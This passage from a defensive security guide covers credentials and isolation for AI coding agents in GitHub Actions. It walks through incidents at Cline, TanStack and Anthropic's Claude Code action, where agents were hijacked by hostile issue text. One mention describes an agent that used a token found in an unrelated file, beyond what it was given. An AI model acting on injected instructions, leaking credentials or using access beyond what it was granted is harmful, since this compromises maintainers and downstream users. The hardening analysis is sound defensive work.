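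The triage workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly releases. A crafted issue title could lead the agent to run an attacker's commands on the runner, and those commands could replace files in the cache. When the nightly workflow restored the files, the attacker's code would run in a job that held the project's publishing credentials. In the graph, the path led from the issue to the agent, the cache, the nightly job and then the publish tokens.

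Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report until he published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes the team had removed the triage workflows and begun replacing credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two stores that carry its editor extension, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

The team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens, but that page did not include the exposed one. Removing the workflows had closed the path to the token, but anyone who already had a copy could still use it.

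On 17 February somebody used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated program. The security company StepSecurity says its monitoring detected the release at 11:40 UTC, about 14 minutes after publication (Likhith, 2026). Cline took roughly eight hours to publish a clean version, mark the bad one as deprecated and revoke the token. By then people had downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times.

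Rizwan reports that the team checked every release since the workflow was introduced and found no other unauthorised version. He explains how an attacker could have obtained the token and credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, but he does not trace the theft. The evidence that the path existed is therefore stronger than the evidence about who used it and when.

Cline removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm without a stored token. When staff replace a credential, they must test that the old one no longer works.

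### TanStack, May 2026

An attack on TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, also passed through a shared cache. The attack involved no coding agent, but an agent that runs code from a stranger's pull request could open the same path.

GitHub offers two main triggers for testing a pull request. When the request comes from a fork (a copy of the repository under the contributor's own account), the `pull_request` trigger gives the job a read-only token and withholds the repository's other secrets. The `pull_request_target` trigger gives the job the original repository's token and secrets, which is useful for tasks such as labelling. This is safe as long as the job runs only the project's own code. If the job fetches and runs the contributor's code, the contributor gains the job's authority. GitHub calls this a "pwn request".

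TanStack had such a workflow. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the attacker combined it with a poisoned cache and a token extracted from a running job. Code from the attacker's pull request placed files in the cache, and TanStack's release workflow later restored them. In six minutes on 11 May, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

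According to TanStack's own account, reposted as traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker took an identity token from the release job's memory rather than stealing a publish token. An identity token is a signed statement of which workflow is running. npm was configured to trust TanStack's release workflow, an arrangement called trusted publishing, so it accepted the token as permission to publish. Replacing the stored secret with trusted publishing had removed one node from the graph but left the edge from the release job to the registry.

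Strobes, a security company, reports that tests failed in TanStack's release workflow and GitHub skipped the publishing step, but the malware had already published the packages from inside the job. An analyst should therefore assume that every step in a job, including those that only run tests, can use any credential the job can request. The malicious versions also carried valid certificates of origin because they had come from the release workflow.

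The malware then spread beyond the project. Like Shai-Hulud in 2025, it collected credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to infect other packages that the credentials' owners maintained. One person's token often covers every repository or package that person can change, so each stolen token added edges to projects with no other connection to TanStack. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) lists Mistral AI and UiPath among dozens of other maintainers affected within hours.

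Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim on the first day. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that outside investigators found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. harbourlog's graph stops at the registry, but in an attack like this one, every machine that installed a harbourlog package would add nodes.

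Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that an outside researcher noticed the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. Afterwards, the project emptied its caches, reduced the number of people who could push code and stopped using `pull_request_target`.

### What GitHub closed in June 2026

GitHub changed two defaults in June 2026 that affect these attacks. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* describes the change to the cache. A job can no longer save files to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that started it, though it can still restore files from that cache. Such events include a new issue and a pull request that starts a `pull_request_target` workflow. Under the new default, neither Cline's triage job nor TanStack's pull-request job could have written to the cache that its project's release workflow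 used.

The rule depends on who can start the workflow, not on who wrote the text the agent reads. Scheduled workflows can still write to the cache. For example, no stranger can start an agent that runs every night to sort the day's new issues, so GitHub treats its trigger as trusted, even though strangers wrote the issues it reads. If that agent has a shell and a release workflow restores the same cache, Cline's path is still open. An official example workflow for Google's Gemini action sorted issues on a schedule, and Wang and colleagues found an exploitable path in it, which Google later fixed.

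A workflow's author can also switch the protection off by declaring a `cache-mode` that allows writing. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* warns that this brings back the risk. Anyone checking a repository should search its workflow files for that setting. In any case, a release workflow should treat restored files as untrusted, as GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises, or do without a cache, as Cline now does.

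The second change is to the official checkout action. Since version 7, released on 18 June, it refuses to fetch a fork's pull-request code in a `pull_request_target` workflow (GitHub, 2026). It also refuses in workflows that run after another workflow finishes, if a pull request triggered the earlier one. GitHub scheduled the same protection to reach older supported versions on 16 July.

Workflow files that request a major version of the action, such as `v4`, receive the July update automatically. Maintainers must manually upgrade files that request an exact version or commit. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* says that the update reaches pipelines pinned to an earlier release, but this is true only of those pinned to a major version. Many careful projects pin to an exact commit to protect themselves from tampering with the action,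 so they did not receive the fix automatically.

The new check covers one way of fetching a stranger's code. GitHub lists several that it does not cover:

- A script can fetch the same code with Git or with GitHub's command-line tool.
- A workflow that starts on a comment can check out a pull request as before.
- A workflow can check out code from an unrelated repository.
- An author can turn off the check with the setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`.

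The first two matter most for coding agents. Maintainers often request a review by posting a comment, and an agent with shell access may fetch the contributor's branch itself and run its tests. The checkout action isn't involved in that fetch, so it cannot block it. If the job also holds a secret, the contributor's code may be able to read it.

Until December 2025, GitHub could run a `pull_request_target` workflow from an old branch that still contained a vulnerable version of the workflow file. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that GitHub now always takes the file from the default branch, so a fix there applies to every pull request.

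GitHub also lets owners block risky triggers altogether. Under policies that GitHub (2026) introduced in June, an organisation can decide which events may start workflows and who may trigger them, whatever an individual workflow file allows. For public repositories with no such policy, GitHub adds one that blocks `pull_request_target`. At first, this default policy only records which runs it would have blocked. GitHub set 2 December 2026 as the date to start enforcing it for repositories that already had it.

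GitHub describes these measures as ways to break common links in a chain of weaknesses, and says that no single one can stop such attacks. The new defaults are a real improvement for projects set up like Cline's or TanStack's, and they take little effort. They change nothing for harbourlog because its path doesn't use a shared cache or code from a fork. That path uses only an issue, a label and a push to an unprotected branch, all of which GitHub allows by design. The triage agent, the fix agent and any stranger with an account can still reach all thirteen credentialed actions.

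## Choosing the identity, scope and lifetime of each credential

GitHub accepted every token on the path from a stranger's issue to harbourlog's packages. The maintainers can shorten that path, or limit the damage it allows, by changing whose identity each credential carries, what it permits and how long it works.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can present a developer's own token, use an account created for it, or act under both identities at once.

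| The agent acts as | What it can reach | Name on its actions | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything her token permits | Hers | Delete the token, which also stops anything else that uses it |
| An app or service account | Whatever the owner granted that account, no matter who asks | The agent's | Suspend or uninstall the app, or disable the account; people keep working |
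| Both together | Only what both the person and the account can reach | Both | Remove either one's access |

A developer's own token needs no setup, but it often permits far more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic personal access token, an older kind that can cover every repository its owner can access. The assistant can then use about 40 tools in all of those repositories, including 16 that can write. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs two read-only tools.

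According to GitHub, organisation owners cannot see or delete a member's classic personal access tokens, though they can block all classic tokens from accessing the organisation. Owners can view and revoke fine-grained tokens, a newer kind that users can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions.

harbourlog already gives each agent an app of its own. If the fix agent misbehaves, uninstalling its app deactivates the app's tokens and doesn't interrupt the maintainers' work. Separate accounts do take effort to run. GitLab is a platform similar to GitHub, and GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* lists the drawbacks there: somebody with maintainer rights has to create each account by hand, and the account works in only one group of projects.

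A more serious weakness is that the account has the same permissions no matter who starts the agent. The fix agent can push code even when a stranger's issue started the chain, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

GitLab's answer is composite identity. One token names both the agent's service account and the person who started the run, and GitLab authorises a request only if both have access:

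permissions of the run = permissions of the agent's account ∩ permissions of the person

According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, an agent's run gets the more restrictive of two roles: that of the agent's account and that of the person who started it. If a Maintainer starts an agent whose account has the lower Developer role, the run gets the Developer role. GitLab (2025) stressed when it announced the design that the rule works in both directions. An agent cannot open a project for someone who lacks access to it, and a person cannot use an agent to read a confidential issue that the agent's account may not see.

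A similar rule would break harbourlog's path. The triage app can read code and edit issues, while the fix app can write code and pull requests. If a fix run were limited to the permissions shared by its own app and the app that applied the label, it could only read code. GitHub's nearest equivalent is an app's user access token, which covers only what both the app and a particular user may do, but a person has to authorise the app first.

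Composite identity limits an agent to the permissions of the person who starts it, not those of the author of the text it reads. If a maintainer asks an agent to fix an issue that contains hostile instructions, the agent gets whichever of her permissions its own account also has. The rule also doesn't suit some jobs, such as triage, because an agent restricted to a stranger's permissions couldn't label the stranger's issue.

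GitLab does not apply composite identity to its chat agent or to scheduled automations. A scheduled run has no human user, so only the service account's role limits what it can do. Composite identity also fails in projects that block new members, because GitLab has to add the service account as a member (GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added*).

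Attribution also affects code review. If a maintainer asks an agent for a change and the agent's account opens the merge request, she could approve code she requested herself, even if the project requires approval from someone other than the author. GitLab's guide for its own developers, also called *Composite Identity*, therefore requires the human to appear as the author of the merge request and the service account as the author of the commits. The audit log names the agent's account "on behalf of" the person, but the events that list an agent's requests leave out Git operations such as copying a repository.

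### Resource, action and condition

A credential's scope has up to three parts: the resources it covers, the actions it permits on them, and the conditions under which it works. harbourlog's triage token covers one repository and permits reading code and editing issues. Its only condition is that it expires after an hour. The publish token covers twelve packages, so anyone who steals it can replace all twelve.

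Platforms don't always offer a scope as narrow as the task. On GitLab, an agent that only reads can use the scopes `read_api` and `read_repository`. An agent that posts comments needs the much broader `api` scope, according to a setup guide from Glean, a workplace search company, and that scope also allows it to change files and open merge requests. The account's role and project memberships then have to limit what the agent can do. On GitHub, harbourlog's maintainers would like to let the triage agent apply labels other than `agent-fix`, but permission to edit issues lets it apply any label.

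They would also like the fix agent to push to any branch except main. An app's permissions can't exclude a single branch, so main needs a branch rule. A narrower token alone won't close harbourlog's path unless it stops the fix agent from pushing code at all.

Scope is also harder to choose for an agent, because nobody knows exactly which permissions it will need until it has planned the work. An agent that summarises issues today may have to repair a failing build tomorrow, which requires write access, and its next task may be in another repository. Owners tend to grant enough access for every task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

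### Permissions on lease

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which agents borrow permissions as they need them. A separate program, the issuer, hands out the credentials. Each agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent may receive without a change of policy. To get permissions beyond the baseline but within the envelope, the agent takes out a lease, which draws on a budget that refills over time.

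The organisation can also set a ceiling that forbids certain combinations outright. In the paper's main example, no session may combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way for the agent to send data out or change something. This is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta".

The price per minute of everything the agent has on lease is:

cost = s × Σ (h × w)

- **w** is the power of a permission. The paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
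- **h** starts at 1 and increases with each recent request, then falls back over time. A burst of requests therefore becomes expensive.
- **s** increases as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It equals 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. For a combination of three parts, s is 1.5 after one part and 3 after two, and the issuer refuses the third.

A part counts for the rest of the session even after the agent gives the permission back, because what the model read may still be in its context. Leases also have a time limit, which in the example is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

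The paper illustrates this with a short simulation. A user has 48 private repositories, maintains a public one and contributes to another. Her agent has to repair a failing build in the public repository she maintains. The agent leases read access at 1.5 units a minute and finds the fault in six minutes. It then adds write access, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, pushes a fix six minutes later and returns both permissions. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units and left write access open more than three times as long.

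Later in the simulation, a public issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent leases read access to one private repository a minute until it has eight leases and too little budget left for a ninth. About 18 minutes after the first of these requests, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight leases. The agent also tries twice to open a pull request on a public repository. The issuer refuses both times because that would complete the combination of access that the ceiling forbids. The ceiling therefore stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could read and for how long.

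Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and do not present the result as empirical. The simulation included no real agent, so it cannot show whether a model that sees the prices will choose cheaper permissions. Other research they cite gives some reason for doubt. In tests with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether visible prices change this behavior or only an enforced budget does.

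The guarantees also depend on every credential passing through the issuer. The agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file, and such a token would not use up any of the agent's budget or count towards the ceiling. The budget also limits only how long an agent holds a permission, not the harm it does in that time, so the paper recommends the ceiling or individual approval for anything irreversible.

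The leases and the ceiling look more useful at present than the prices, because neither depends on how the model behaves. A project can approximate a lease without the issuer. For example, GitHub can issue an app token limited to named repositories and a subset of the app's permissions. A workflow could read with one token and create a second, with write access, only when it has a change to push. This works only if the agent cannot reach the app's private key, because it could use that key to create a more powerful token.

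### How long each credential works

The table gives the limits for credentials that a coding agent is likely to hold or find. Most of the GitHub figures come from GitHub's own reference list. The last column matters as much as the lifetime, because a credential that expires quickly offers little protection if its holder can easily get another.

| Credential | How long it works | What its holder needs to get another |
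|---|---|---|
| GitHub classic personal token | No fixed limit; GitHub revokes it after a year without use | The user's login |
| GitHub fine-grained personal token | Up to a year, or without limit if the user chooses | The user's login |
| Deploy key (SSH key for one repository) | Until someone deletes it | Administrator access to the repository |
| App token | 1 hour | The app's private key, which does not expire |
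| App token that acts for a user | 8 hours by default | A refresh token, which lasts 6 months |
| Job token | Until the job ends, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 on the project's own | A new run of the workflow |
| AWS cloud session | 1 hour by default, 12 at most | A stored key, or an identity token that AWS accepts |
| npm publish token | At most 90 days, under limits npm set in late 2025 | The maintainer's npm login |
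| Codex login | Access token: short-lived; refresh token: no expiry, according to Aikido | The refresh token |

The Codex entry comes from a theft that the security company Aikido uncovered in 2026. Eriksen's *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* describes an npm package that gave users of OpenAI's coding agent a web interface. The package worked as advertised and had about 27,000 downloads a week. About a month after its first release, new versions began sending the user's Codex login file to an outside server. The malicious code was never in the package's public GitHub source, so developers could not have found it by reviewing the source there.

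The login file held an access token and a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens. Eriksen states that the refresh token doesn't expire, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in any of the coverage. If he is right, a thief can keep using the account even if each access token expires quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* adds that the thief could spend the victim's credits and see code the victim works on through Codex. Removing the package prevents further thefts, but a stolen refresh token still works until someone revokes it.

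An inventory should therefore include the agent's own login. People may overlook it because it belongs to the tool rather than to the project.

### Exchanging an identity token for a cloud credential

harbourlog's release workflow still uses a stored cloud key. The maintainers can replace it with an exchange in which the job proves which workflow it belongs to and receives a temporary credential. With AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the exchange has five steps:

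1. The workflow file gives the job the permission `id-token: write`. Despite its name, this permission does not allow the job to write to anything. It only lets the job request identity tokens.
2. GitHub places an address and a request credential in the job's environment variables. The job uses them to ask for an identity token and names the service that will receive it, called the audience.
3. GitHub returns a signed token that contains claims, which are statements about the job. They include the repository, the branch, the event that started the workflow and the account that caused it. The sample token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* expires after 300 seconds.
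4. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and the expiry time. It then compares the claims with the trust policy of the role that the job wants to use.
5. If they match, AWS issues a temporary credential for the role. A separate permissions policy determines what the role can do.

GitHub describes the resulting credential as valid only for a single job. On AWS, though, it lasts until the session expires. If a job requests a one-hour session and finishes after four minutes, the credential still works for another 56 minutes.

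The protection depends largely on the trust policy, and usually on one claim called the subject. GitHub builds this text from the names of the owner and repository, followed by some detail about the job. A loose policy uses a wildcard, written as an asterisk, for that detail. Without AWS's syntax, its two conditions are:

```
audience  equals   sts.amazonaws.com
subject   matches  repo:harbourlog/harbourlog:*
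```

Any job in the repository that can request an identity token may now use the role, from any branch. AWS accepts even looser policies, such as one that covers every repository in an organisation. In AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, the repository and branch fields are optional, and a field left blank becomes a wildcard. AWS does reject a policy with no subject condition or with only a wildcard. Such a policy would admit workflows from other people's repositories. AWS checks for this when someone creates or edits the policy, so an old role may still have one.

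A policy that names only the main branch, the narrowest example AWS gives, would be too broad for harbourlog. A workflow that starts on a new issue runs on the default branch, so the triage job and the release job would have the same subject. If anyone added `id-token: write` to the triage workflow, its agent could use the deployment role.

A tighter policy names a deployment environment, a label that a job can carry on GitHub and to which the owner can attach rules:

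```
audience  equals  sts.amazonaws.com
subject   equals  repo:harbourlog@123456/harbourlog@456789:environment:website
```

Only a job that declares the `website` environment gets this subject. This subject no longer includes the branch, so the maintainers must also set the environment to accept only jobs from `main`. Otherwise, anyone who can add a workflow file on another branch could declare the same environment and use the role.

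The numbers after the @ signs permanently identify the owner and the repository. Subjects used to contain only names, so if an organisation gave up its name and somebody else registered it, the new owner's workflows could produce a subject that a cloud role still trusted. GitHub (2026) added the numbers for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Owners of other repositories have to opt in and then update their trust policies to match.

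The first version of the format joined names and numbers with a hyphen, which BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* criticised. GitHub names can contain hyphens and digits, so a name alone could look like a name joined to a number. In June, GitHub switched to @, which names cannot contain.

An AWS trust policy can also test several claims separately instead of relying on the subject claim. AWS (2026) introduced this in February, and the claims a policy can test include the repository's numeric ID, the branch, the environment and the path of a reusable workflow. GitHub's guide to setting up the exchange with AWS still contains a note that AWS doesn't support custom claims.

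### How much a short lifetime helps

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or its owner revokes it, whichever comes first:

usable window = min(time from theft to expiry, time from theft to revocation)

Suppose someone steals a 90-day token on the day a maintainer creates it, and the maintainer discovers the theft and revokes the token 8 days later. The thief has had 192 hours to use it. If someone steals a one-hour token 10 minutes after it is created, the thief has at most 50 minutes, about 230 times less, even if nobody notices the theft.

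Most of this advantage comes from slow detection. If the maintainer revoked either token 20 minutes after the theft, the thief would have the same 20 minutes to use it. But an eight-day delay is realistic, because that much time passed at Cline between Khan's public warning and the unauthorised release.

Fifty minutes is still enough time for a prepared attacker. The TanStack attacker needed six minutes, and the agent at PocketOS reportedly needed nine seconds. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do later with a copied credential, but it does little against an attacker who controls the agent during the job, because the job needs a working credential.

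The calculation also changes if the agent can obtain new tokens. The triage app's token expires after an hour, but an agent that finds the app's private key can create another. Similarly, a job with `id-token: write` can request identity tokens for as long as it runs, and when it ends, a stranger may be able to start another job by opening a new issue. In both cases, the agent has standing authority even though each token is short-lived. The formula should therefore use the expiry time of the right to obtain tokens, and that right often doesn't expire.

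### The Claude Code action, January 2026

The default workflow for Anthropic's Claude Code action shows how much authority an identity token can give a job. Its `permissions` block lets the job read code, issues, pull requests and the results of other workflows, but it also includes `id-token: write`. A maintainer who didn't know what that permission does would probably record the job as read-only.

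RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the Claude Code action sends the job's identity token to Anthropic's server, which returns a token for Anthropic's GitHub app. The returned token can write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The job could therefore use its identity to get much wider permissions than the narrow ones it had been given on GitHub.

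Anthropic meant only people with write access to be able to start the agent. However, the action's check also let through any GitHub app, on the assumption that a project's administrators had installed it. In fact, anyone can register an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository. One of the action's two modes made a further check that a human had started it, but the other did not. The chain of authority ran as follows:

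1. A stranger's app could start the agent and supply the text it read.
2. An agent that followed the text could disclose the credential with which its job requested identity tokens.
3. With that credential, the stranger could obtain an identity token and exchange it for the app token.
4. The app token could change the project's code and workflow files.

Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so a successful attacker could have changed the code that other projects load when they run the action. RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories. The Hacker News reports no public sign that anyone used it against a real project, though attackers exploited related weaknesses elsewhere, including at Cline.

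RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and within four days Anthropic fixed the faulty check so that it refused apps by default. Over the following months, Anthropic also made secrets harder to leak, for example by removing them from the environment of programs the agent starts. Version 1.0.94 of the action includes these fixes.

The fixes RyotaK describes all keep the exchange, which the action's default setup needs. A project that wants an agent with fewer permissions can give the action a narrower token and leave out `id-token: write`. If a job has that permission, its row in the inventory should list every service that accepts identity tokens from the repository, including the agent's vendor.

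The tokens in this chain were all short-lived. The sample identity token lasts five minutes and the app token lasts an hour. But until Anthropic fixed the check, a stranger could have started the agent again with another issue.

### harbourlog without its cloud key

The maintainers keep a separate app for each of their two agents, because deleting an app then stops only the agent that uses it. They move the website update into a separate job, which declares the environment `website` and is the only job with `id-token: write`. The deployment role gets the tight trust policy above, and its permissions policy allows it only to replace the website's files. The maintainers then delete the cloud key and check that AWS rejects it.

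Before this change, the four workflows used five standing credentials: the cloud key, the publish token, the model key and the private keys of the two apps. Replacing the cloud key left four. A thief who copies the new cloud credential can use it for at most an hour, whereas the old key would have worked until a maintainer noticed the theft.

The number of reachable credentialed actions is still thirteen, because the fix agent can still push to main, and the release job and the new website job both use whatever is there.

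## Keeping secrets and write access away from the agent's process

Both of harbourlog's agents hold a write token while they read text that strangers have written. The maintainers can keep the agents and move the tokens to programs that follow fixed rules. This takes six changes:

1. Restrict who and what may start the agent.
2. Give each job read-only permissions unless it has to write.
3. Bind each secret to the branch, environment or workflow that needs it.
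4. Move writes into a second job.
5. Put the model key and tool tokens behind a proxy.
6. Limit the network addresses the agent can reach.

The first three need only settings and a few lines in a workflow file. The others need extra jobs or programs, but they protect the credentials more.

### Triggers, permissions and stored secrets

The fix workflow should start only when a maintainer applies the `agent-fix` label. A condition in the workflow file can check the account that applied the label against a list of the two maintainers. The triage agent can then no longer start the fix workflow. No fix begins until a maintainer has seen the issue, but the maintainers had intended that anyway.

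A condition in a workflow file isn't always enough, because for some events, such as a push, GitHub runs the version of the file in the commit that caused the event. Anyone who can push can therefore delete the condition. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* says the central policies introduced in June close this gap because GitHub checks them before a run starts. Their rules can name individual users, roles and apps, so an organisation could let only maintainers start a release by hand. Without such rules, anyone with write access can trigger workflows, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*.

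These rules suit harbourlog less well, because a rule that let only maintainers start workflows from issue events would also stop triage, which has to run for strangers. In larger organisations, a likely mistake is leaving a rule in evaluate mode, which records runs without blocking them. People who write conditions sometimes list the accounts to refuse instead of those to allow, which admits every account they didn't think of.

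A `permissions` block at the top of a workflow file applies to every job that has no block of its own, so write access added there for one job also goes to the others. Giving each job its own block avoids this. An agent's job usually needs only read access to code and issues, and limiting it to that removes every edge that starts from the job token's power to push, label or comment. A separate job then has to post the agent's reply.

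The block limits only the job token. harbourlog's job tokens were already read-only, and its agents used app tokens to write. The maintainers therefore have to take the app tokens out of the agents' jobs as well. They should also leave out `id-token: write`, which let the Claude Code action's job obtain a much more powerful token.

The third change moves stored secrets into deployment environments, which harbourlog already uses to restrict access to its cloud role. An environment can also hold secrets, and only jobs that declare the environment receive them. The maintainers move the publish token into an environment called `release`, put each app's private key in an environment too, and restrict these environments to jobs from the main branch. Someone who can add a workflow file on another branch can no longer use these secrets.

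This takes a few minutes per secret, but an owner can easily get it wrong by creating the environment without restricting which branches can use it, or by copying the secret into it and leaving the original in the repository's list. Even a correct setup doesn't protect a secret from someone who can push to main, because a job running on main meets every condition. harbourlog's fix agent can still push to main until the maintainers take away its write token.

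### A second job for writes

In a staged write, the agent's job saves a proposed change as a file. A separate job downloads the file, treats it as untrusted, and checks it before making the change. Only this second job has a token that can write.

For harbourlog's triage agent, the write job accepts one comment and up to three labels from a fixed list that excludes `agent-fix`. For the fix agent, it accepts one patch, rejects any change to a workflow file, pushes the rest to a new branch and opens a pull request. The write job chooses the branch name, so the agent cannot select main. These limits remove the edges from the agents to main and to the `agent-fix` label.

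The fix workflow looked roughly like this before the changes:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
jobs:
  fix:
    # The triage agent can apply this label.
    if: github.event.label.name == 'agent-fix'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read        # limits the job token, not the app token
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7       # saves the job token on disk
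      - run: ./ci/make-app-token.sh     # can leave the app's key in memory
        env:
          APP_KEY: ${{ secrets.FIX_APP_KEY }}
      - run: ./ci/run-agent.sh          # agent holds app token and model key
        env:
          MODEL_KEY: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
```

Afterwards it has two jobs:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]
jobs:
  agent:
    # Only the two maintainers can start the agent.
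    if: >-
      github.event.label.name == 'agent-fix' &&
      contains(fromJSON('["maintainer-1","maintainer-2"]'), github.actor)
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false    # leaves no token on disk
      # Starts the agent in a container with limited network access.
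      # The model key goes to a proxy outside that container.
      - run: ./ci/run-agent-isolated.sh
        env:
          MODEL_KEY: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: proposal
          path: proposal.patch          # the agent's proposed change
  write:
    needs: agent
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: fix-writes             # holds the app's private key
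    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7       # fresh copy of the checking script
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: proposal
      - run: ./ci/open-pull-request.sh  # checks the patch, never runs it
        env:
          APP_KEY: ${{ secrets.FIX_APP_KEY }}
```

The extra job makes each run slower. The agent can run tests in its own container, but it finishes before the write job starts, so it can't push a change, wait for the project's full test workflow and try again in the same run.

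One way to misconfigure this design is to let the second job carry out whatever the agent proposes, as in the labelling scripts that Wang and colleagues found. Another is to run the project's tests on the patch inside the write job to save time. The agent's code would then run in the same job as the app's private key, much as the attacker's code ran in TanStack's release job, which had permission to publish.

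### Proxies and network limits

The agent's job still needs the model key, but a proxy can hold it for the agent. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the model vendor. As with a tool server, a hijacked agent cannot copy the key but can still use it, here to make paid model calls.

The proxy has to run somewhere the agent cannot enter. If both run on the same GitHub Linux runner, an agent with administrator access may be able to read the key from the proxy's memory. A proxy is also one more program to maintain, and it works only with agents that can send their model requests to a different address.

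According to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), workflows built with GitHub Agentic Workflows can now call Copilot's models with the job token instead of a stored personal token. The workflow needs the permission `copilot-requests: write`, and the organisation pays for the calls through its Copilot plan.

The last change is to limit the agent to a list of network addresses, such as GitHub and a package registry. Somebody has to maintain the list, and builds fail when a necessary address is missing. A wildcard that covers a whole hosting service can undo the protection, since an attacker may be able to rent space there. The agent can also still leak data through any allowed site where it can post.

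Willison describes a different arrangement, in which the agent program stays outside the sandbox and only the code it executes runs inside. His version can also limit which hosts that code contacts and replace credentials on its behalf.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

Two volunteers would find it hard to write the isolation script in the example above. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub launched in 2026, supplies the containers, the proxy, the network limits and the write jobs. An author writes the agent's instructions as ordinary text in a Markdown file, under a header that lists the agent's permissions, the writes it may propose and the addresses it may contact. A compiler turns the file into a normal workflow with several jobs.

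GitHub's *Under the hood* describes a threat model in which an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the channels it is allowed. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds that an attacker may run any code inside the agent's container. The model excludes attacks on hardware, attacks on cryptography, and covert channels, which leak data through side effects such as timing.

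The design has three layers:

| Layer | What it controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | The virtual machine and the containers that separate the agent from trusted programs | A flaw in the machine's kernel, the container software or a trusted program, which can also defeat the other layers |
| Configuration | Which programs start, how they connect and which token each receives | A setting that gives a program too much access |
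| Planning | The order of the stages and the data that passes between them | A stage that permits too much, or an error in the checks between stages |

The planning layer cannot correct a token that was too broad from the start. The compiler catches some bad settings before the workflow runs. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects wildcard domains and write permissions for the agent, and it requires an explicit network setting. An exception is `id-token: write`, which GitHub allows without a staged write. For this permission, the compiler only issues a reminder to check the trust policies of the services that accept the identity token.

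When a run starts, the workflow checks the role of the person who triggered it and cleans the text the agent will read. It disables mentions of other users, turns HTML tags into plain text, removes links to unlisted sites and cuts off very long input. A hostile instruction in plain English passes through these steps unchanged.

The agent then starts in its own container. Three trusted containers control what it can reach:

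- The firewall lets the agent contact only the listed domains.
- The API proxy holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model.
- The MCP gateway holds the tokens for the agent's tools and starts each tool server in a separate container. The author chooses which operations each server offers. The GitHub server can read issues and search code, for example, but it cannot write.

GitHub says in its architecture document that the API proxy does not distinguish between callers, so any code in the agent's container can use it.

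When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it calls another tool server, which records the request in a file. After the agent exits, a second agent, which has no write access, checks the file for leaked secrets and malicious code. No request is carried out unless it approves. This check is useful but offers weaker protection than the containers, because the second agent is also a language model and reads text that a hijacked agent may have written. Owners can add ordinary scanners such as TruffleHog at this stage.

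Write jobs then carry out the requests, each with only the permissions it needs. A job that creates issues, for instance, cannot push code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires these checks before any write:

1. The request must be of a type that the author has enabled, and it must have the right structure.
2. The number of requests of that type must not exceed the author's limit.
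3. The job cleans the text and removes links to domains that the author hasn't allowed.
4. If the request concerns another repository, the author must have listed that repository by its exact name.
5. Any reference to another item, such as a parent issue, must lead to a real one.

If an author allows three new issues per run and a hijacked agent requests fifty, the job rejects all fifty instead of creating the first three. If a request fails another check, the job rejects only that request.

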